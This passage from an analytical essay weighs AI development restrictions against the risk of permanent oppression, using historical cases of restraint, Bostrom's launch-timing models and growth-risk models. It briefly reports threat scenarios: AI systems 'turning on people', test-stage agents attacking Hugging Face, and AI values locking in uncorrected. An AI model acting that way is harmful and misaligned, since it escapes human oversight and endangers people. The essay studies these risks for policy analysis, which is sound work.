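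Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. A fixed end date alone would let companies prepare to race as soon as it arrived. Conditions that depend on safety are harder to check. Companies would try to satisfy the wording without removing the danger, while opponents of AI might try to keep the limits after the danger had gone. Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest large AI data centre took to build. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, which gives other countries longer to react but may discourage some from joining.

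Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. He considers it useful for judging a pause of a century but much less so for one of a thousand years. Fifty years would be long enough to matter a great deal for AI safety, and for many people to die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured.

### How people choose the cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people gave up a valuable technology because it might harm others. Since it selects for restraint, its list can't show how often people pursue such technologies anyway. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis.

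Some proposed examples of technological restraint probably involved little restraint. *Paths Untaken* includes electric cars, which had a large share of the American market around 1900, and attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol engines were more masculine. Poor batteries are a more likely reason. AI Impacts has a related doubt about its own cases, which include nuclear power. Society would have gained from more nuclear power, but much of the gain was cleaner air, which no electricity company could sell. Electricity companies that passed up this benefit therefore didn't resist much temptation, whereas AI companies expect to earn a great deal.

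Maas argues that there can also be an opposite bias, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they never built, such as the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. When a government abandons a project, historians may also assume that it would never have worked. Even so, Maas doesn't think the record makes restraint on AI likely. Past projects were easier to abandon if they took many years to produce benefits, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to one institution. AI has customers at every stage and many competing developers.

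The examples do refute the idea that people always build whatever is profitable. Grace cites the US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She also criticises people who dismiss any limit that can't last forever as worthless. A restriction that delays dangerous AI by ten years may be valuable even if it's certain to fail after that.

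### Effects on the long run

A restriction counts as a trajectory change only if it does more than delay a technology that arrives anyway. The recombinant DNA moratorium clearly doesn't qualify. Drug laws have put millions of people in prison and affected the politics of several countries, but there's little sign that they have changed the direction of civilisation. Limits on nuclear power led to more carbon emissions, some of which will warm the planet for thousands of years, though countries can still build reactors or replace fossil fuels with other energy sources.

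Nuclear weapons controls are the strongest candidate. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year with nine nuclear powers and 1.5% with 25, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years would be about 61% with nine and 47% with 25. The annual percentages are invented, and a nuclear war might not permanently ruin humanity's prospects. But an effect of that size would make the NPT one of the most important agreements ever signed, and nobody could detect that effect just by observing a world where the war hadn't happened.

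A permanent worldwide ban on germline editing could matter even more, because it would stop people from deliberately changing human nature. But it's far too early to call the ban permanent, since the editing tool that made the question urgent dates only from 2012, and a safe and popular treatment could change many people's minds.

Maas also lists a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns. "Ban" is too strong, since lords kept guns and licensed gunsmiths went on making them, but Japan's weapons technology did fall far behind Europe's. In 1853 Americans arrived in warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan then modernised so quickly that it defeated Russia in a war in 1905. Foreign competition ended the restriction, and most of its effect on Japanese weapons disappeared within two generations. A worldwide limit on computing would face no foreign competition, so the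 Japanese case is little help in judging whether people would eventually lift one.

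## Models and estimates that weigh delay against lock-in

Nobody has tried a worldwide limit on computing, so history can't show how long one should last or how much danger it would have to remove to be worthwhile. Philosophers and economists have instead built simple mathematical models of slowing technology down. The best delay in these models ranges from none to millions of years, mostly because they differ in whose lives count and how dangerous the world is during the delay.

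### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom made the astronomical waste argument in 2003. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If humanity eventually settles it, and ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, and Bostrom wrote that, for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

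Taken literally, this would justify almost any restriction on computers that made extinction slightly less likely. Matthew Barnett objects that the argument needs four assumptions, none of which he finds overwhelmingly compelling:

1. Twice as many resources make a future twice as good.
2. It wouldn't be bad for everyone alive to die painlessly if an equally good civilisation replaced them.
3. Delay doesn't affect how good the eventual civilisation is.
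4. Well-being in the distant future counts as much as well-being today.

The fourth assumption greatly affects the result. If each year counted 1% less than the year before, raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% would justify a delay of only about 13 months. Many philosophers reject such discounting because pain is no less bad for happening later, but the 10-million-year figure depends on rejecting it completely.

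Barnett's objection to the third assumption matters most for computing. People who worry about AI often say that human values are fragile. Barnett argues that if this is so, they should also expect long periods of cultural and biological change to damage those values. A future only 1.1% less valuable would cancel the gain from raising the odds of survival from 90% to 91%. On Bostrom's 2003 view, a ten-year delay would barely reduce the future's value, but ten years under an agency that permanently reduced people's freedom might reduce it by far more than 1.1%.

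### Counting only people now alive

Someone who cares only about people alive today has much more reason to hurry, since most of them will die during a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would give those people the most years of life. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because 170,000 people die every day.

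In his simplest model, the choice is between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

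This is true for any x below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

An average can also be high when most people die. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies, in which case the same calculation would favour a launch certain to kill 96% of people, provided the rest lived for 1,400 years. His later models are somewhat more cautious because they give less weight to extra years in an already long life.

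The next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the chance of disaster if the launch happened today, and r the continuous rate at which that chance falls. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if the answer is negative. The table applies this formula to several cases.

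| Chance of disaster today | If it falls 2% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 19.7 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

If safety improves by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only until the risk of disaster has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at first. After that, people now alive would lose more from ordinary deaths during another year of waiting than they would gain from the extra safety.

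In this model, a restriction that cut the risk from 10% to 6% would be worth a delay of less than two years, compared with about 40 million years by the 2003 argument. The same philosopher produced both results, and most of the difference comes from whether future generations count.

Changing the other assumptions has smaller effects. Discounting future years by 3% annually lengthens the 9.4-year wait in the table to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence would also be much more pleasant, people should launch sooner. Giving extra weight to the interests of old, sick and poor people also shortens the wait, because they have the least to lose from an early launch.

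A cure for ageing that didn't need superintelligence could considerably change how long it makes sense to wait for safer AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years with less risk of dying than they would face in a ten-year wait today. He doesn't estimate how likely such a cure is, although his case for hurrying is much weaker if one is coming. A limit on training new AI would not rule out such a cure if it left existing models and computers available to medical researchers.

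### Pausing at the last moment

Bostrom also separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. After perhaps a year, they will have solved the easier problems and progress will slow. In most of his examples, the best pause lasts months or a few years. It can even be worth reaching AGI sooner to leave time for the pause.

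He also adds safety tests to the model. The chance of failing each test equals the system's true risk, so a very dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. People then do better by deciding in advance how to respond to test results than by choosing a launch date.

Bostrom's reasoning supports building Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" for AI development more than using it now. A cap on chips mostly slows the early stage, when he estimates that a year of delay adds less safety than it would later. But he assumes that people can safely study a dangerous system before releasing it. That assumption is doubtful, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were still being tested.

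Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move AI into secret military projects. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and be less willing to pause later. Of the pauses he considers, he worries least about one that a leading company takes while it is ahead, because competitors would soon catch up and end it. A tightly enforced international ban is more likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere else.

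He describes one way this could happen without anybody intending it. The people in charge might always be neither very old nor very sick, so they would personally benefit from waiting a few more decades. By then, a new group in the same position might have replaced them.

In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader worried that people would quote the paper's calculations to support racing to build superintelligence. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but thought it could be part of one.

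### When standing still is dangerous

Waiting can also endanger future generations, because other existential risks continue in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those risks against the danger of launching AI too early. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk.

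Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is about 22 years if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year, but only about 16 months if that chance is 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. They call the danger from technologies that already exist state risk, and the danger from developing new ones transition risk. If all the risk is state risk, the chance that humanity never suffers a man-made existential catastrophe is e^(−X), where

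X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ Ȧ dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and Ȧ is how fast technology advances. A larger Ȧ makes X smaller because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. If progress stops, the yearly risk stays above zero forever, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving the next thousand years is 37%, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is less than 1 in 20,000.

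MacAskill makes the same argument about stagnation in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares humanity to an unroped climber on a cliff, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay where they are but will be safe if they reach the top.

Technological progress may never bring civilization to a safe level of risk, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to hope that it will. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of spending less and staying alive more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". Yearly risk would rise at first and later fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

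In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the yearly risk is now 0.1% and the long-run chance of survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same method, freezing all technology for ten years would lower it by about 0.65 points.

That makes the argument about stagnation fairly weak against a short restriction. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, it would take about 43 years of complete stagnation to cancel the benefit of cutting the risk from AI from 10% to 6%. A limit on AI chips would also leave most other technologies free to advance. The argument is much stronger against an indefinite worldwide ban on faster computers. It would also be stronger if the yearly risk were 1%, because about four years of complete stagnation would then cancel the benefit.

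### When faster growth adds to the risk

The result can reverse if growth speeds up dangerous technologies without speeding up the safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace unaffected by other technology, so speeding up that technology can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. This could apply to AI if progress in safety research depended mostly on time, while AI development depended mostly on chips.

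Transition risk can reverse the result too. In one version of the model, the risk per year is proportional to the speed of progress, Ȧ, raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, because each invention is equally dangerous whenever it comes. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk from the same set of inventions, as might happen in a race in which companies skip safety tests. If all the danger came from new inventions, stopping progress completely would be safest.

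Good policy can offset some of this. With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, faster growth would still lower the risk for any ζ below 5, provided society was already making the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety. They admit that this exaggerates the benefit of doing things quickly, because they assume one safety effort can cover many experiments at once, and that bad enough policy could make faster growth dangerous.

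The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version, *Existential risk and growth* (2020), which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to a summary of his paper, Thorstad objected that it tied risk to consumption, although new technology probably drives the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model avoids this problem. A commenter in an earlier online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected instead that fear of conquest may lead countries to keep building dangerous weapons, however rich they become. This objection is serious here because the United States and China are already rich and still racing each other.

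*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy run by AI in which growth threatens humanity, for instance by changing the environment. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises the risk by the same amount every decade. If the AI's values had become fixed before anyone noticed the problem, it might go uncorrected.

In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, transition risk can cap that rate. A government could therefore accept their argument against stagnation and still think AI in particular is advancing too fast.

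### A break-even calculation

None of these models estimates the probability that restricting computing would lead to permanent oppression, but one can calculate how high that probability would have to be for the risk to outweigh a given benefit.

Suppose a restriction cuts the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 6%. If humanity avoids catastrophe, there is a probability q that the restriction leads to permanent oppression, which destroys a share d of the future's value. The restriction breaks even when

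0.94 × (1 − qd) = 0.90

This gives qd of about 4.3%. If oppression would destroy 90% of the future's value, the restriction is worthwhile as long as q is below 4.7%. If it would destroy half, q can be as high as 8.5%. Oppression that destroyed 90% of the future's value would itself count as an existential catastrophe, but treating it separately here makes the trade-off visible.

The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the world is without the restriction. In each row below, the restriction removes 40% of the risk.

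| Catastrophe risk without the restriction | Risk with it | Highest acceptable q if d is 0.9 | Highest acceptable q if d is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.45% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 32% | 57% |

Two people who agree on how likely a restriction is to end in tyranny could still reasonably disagree about whether to adopt it. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone might accept a terrible political risk that would seem absurd to take to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1%.

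A world without restrictions could also end in permanent oppression, for example if one government used AI to dominate the others. If the chance of that is 5% and d is 0.9, the restriction would be worthwhile as long as the chance of permanent oppression under the restriction was below about 9.5%. If the restriction made such domination less likely, q would be negative, and the restriction would be worthwhile on both counts.

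A good case for one restriction might not justify extending it, so each extension needs its own calculation. In an invented example, inspecting data centres cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6% and adds no risk of permanent oppression. Extending the rules to household computers cuts the risk of catastrophe to 5.5%. With d at 0.9, the extension is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.6 percentage points to the risk of permanent oppression.

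### If the oppression ends

The calculation so far treats all oppression as permanent. Let s be the chance that an oppressive system, once established, never ends, and suppose for now that temporary oppression has no effect on the long-run future. The break-even condition becomes

q × s × d = 4.3%

With d at 0.9, the highest acceptable probability of oppression, q, is 4.7% if the system is certain to be permanent. It rises to 9.5% if the chance of permanence is 50%, and to 47% if that chance is 10%. If the chance of permanence is below about 4.7%, even certain oppression wouldn't cancel the benefit.

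As that last result shows, an 80-year tyranny that ruined billions of lives would count for almost nothing in this calculation, because the future might last for millions of years. Temporary oppression could also do lasting damage. If it made the rest of the future 1% less valuable, the acceptable q with s at 10% would fall from 47% to 43%.

Even a small yearly chance of collapse makes permanence very unlikely. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the yearly risk below 0.07%, and no past government has come close to that. The AI systems that Finnveden and colleagues describe might make such a low risk possible, so s depends largely on whether the enforcers have advanced AI of their own.

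The benefits of a restriction might also be temporary. A pause that postpones a dangerous launch without making it safer doesn't reduce the total risk. If only half of the reduction from 10% to 6% lasts after the restriction ends, the acceptable q falls to 2.4%, assuming permanent oppression and a d of 0.9.

### Published probabilities

A few writers have put numbers on parts of this problem. In 2008, Caplan put the overall chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 5% and also gave estimates that depended on the number of independent countries. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report odds for Plan A from a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the plan.

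| Source and date | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | A world totalitarian government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% |
| Caplan, 2008 | The same, if the number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Caplan, 2008 | The same, if the number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause in the next 100 years | About 1 in 6 |
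| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next 100 years | About 1 in 10 |
| Barnett, 2023 | Legal restrictions with no fixed end date delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years | "between a 10% and 50% chance" |
| Plan A's authors, July 2026 | "Plan A (or something like it)" happens | 5–20% |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | "total catastrophe", even if Plan A happens | "roughly" 15% |

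These estimates are personal judgements about quite different events. Ord's cover a century and Caplan's cover at least two thousand years. Barnett predicted that a long ban might happen, but did not estimate how likely it was to end in tyranny. Ord discusses permanent global totalitarianism, which he calls a "world in chains". *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, describes this as a loss similar to extinction, but Ord's list has no separate figure for it.

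Caplan's conditional figures come closest to an estimate of how political change affects the chance of lasting tyranny. If a restriction made a single world government 10 percentage points more likely, the difference between his 25% and 0.1% implies that the restriction would add about 2.5 points to the chance of lasting totalitarianism, roughly half the break-even level of 4.7%. But Caplan wasn't estimating the effect of a computing treaty, and an agreement under which rival countries inspect each other needn't lead to a world government.

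Kokotajlo's figures suggest that Plan A has a very large benefit. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, but puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. If the chance of AI systems turning on people were 50%, and every such case were an existential catastrophe, Plan A would break even if it added a 46% chance of permanent oppression that destroyed 90% of the future's value. However, the 15% may already include some political disasters, and he gave the two estimates in answer to different questions.

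Plan A also does much more than restrict computing, so even if it reduced the risk as much as Kokotajlo thinks, his figures would not show how much of the reduction came from controlling chips. Ord's estimates have a related problem, because they already allow for people responding to the dangers, perhaps by restricting computing.

To estimate the effect of restricting computers, forecasters would need to give separate probabilities for extinction and permanent oppression, with and without one clearly defined rule, such as MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. They would also need to say what they expected to happen after the rule ended. Asking them about extending the same rule to household machines would show how much safety they thought the extension would add, and how much political risk.
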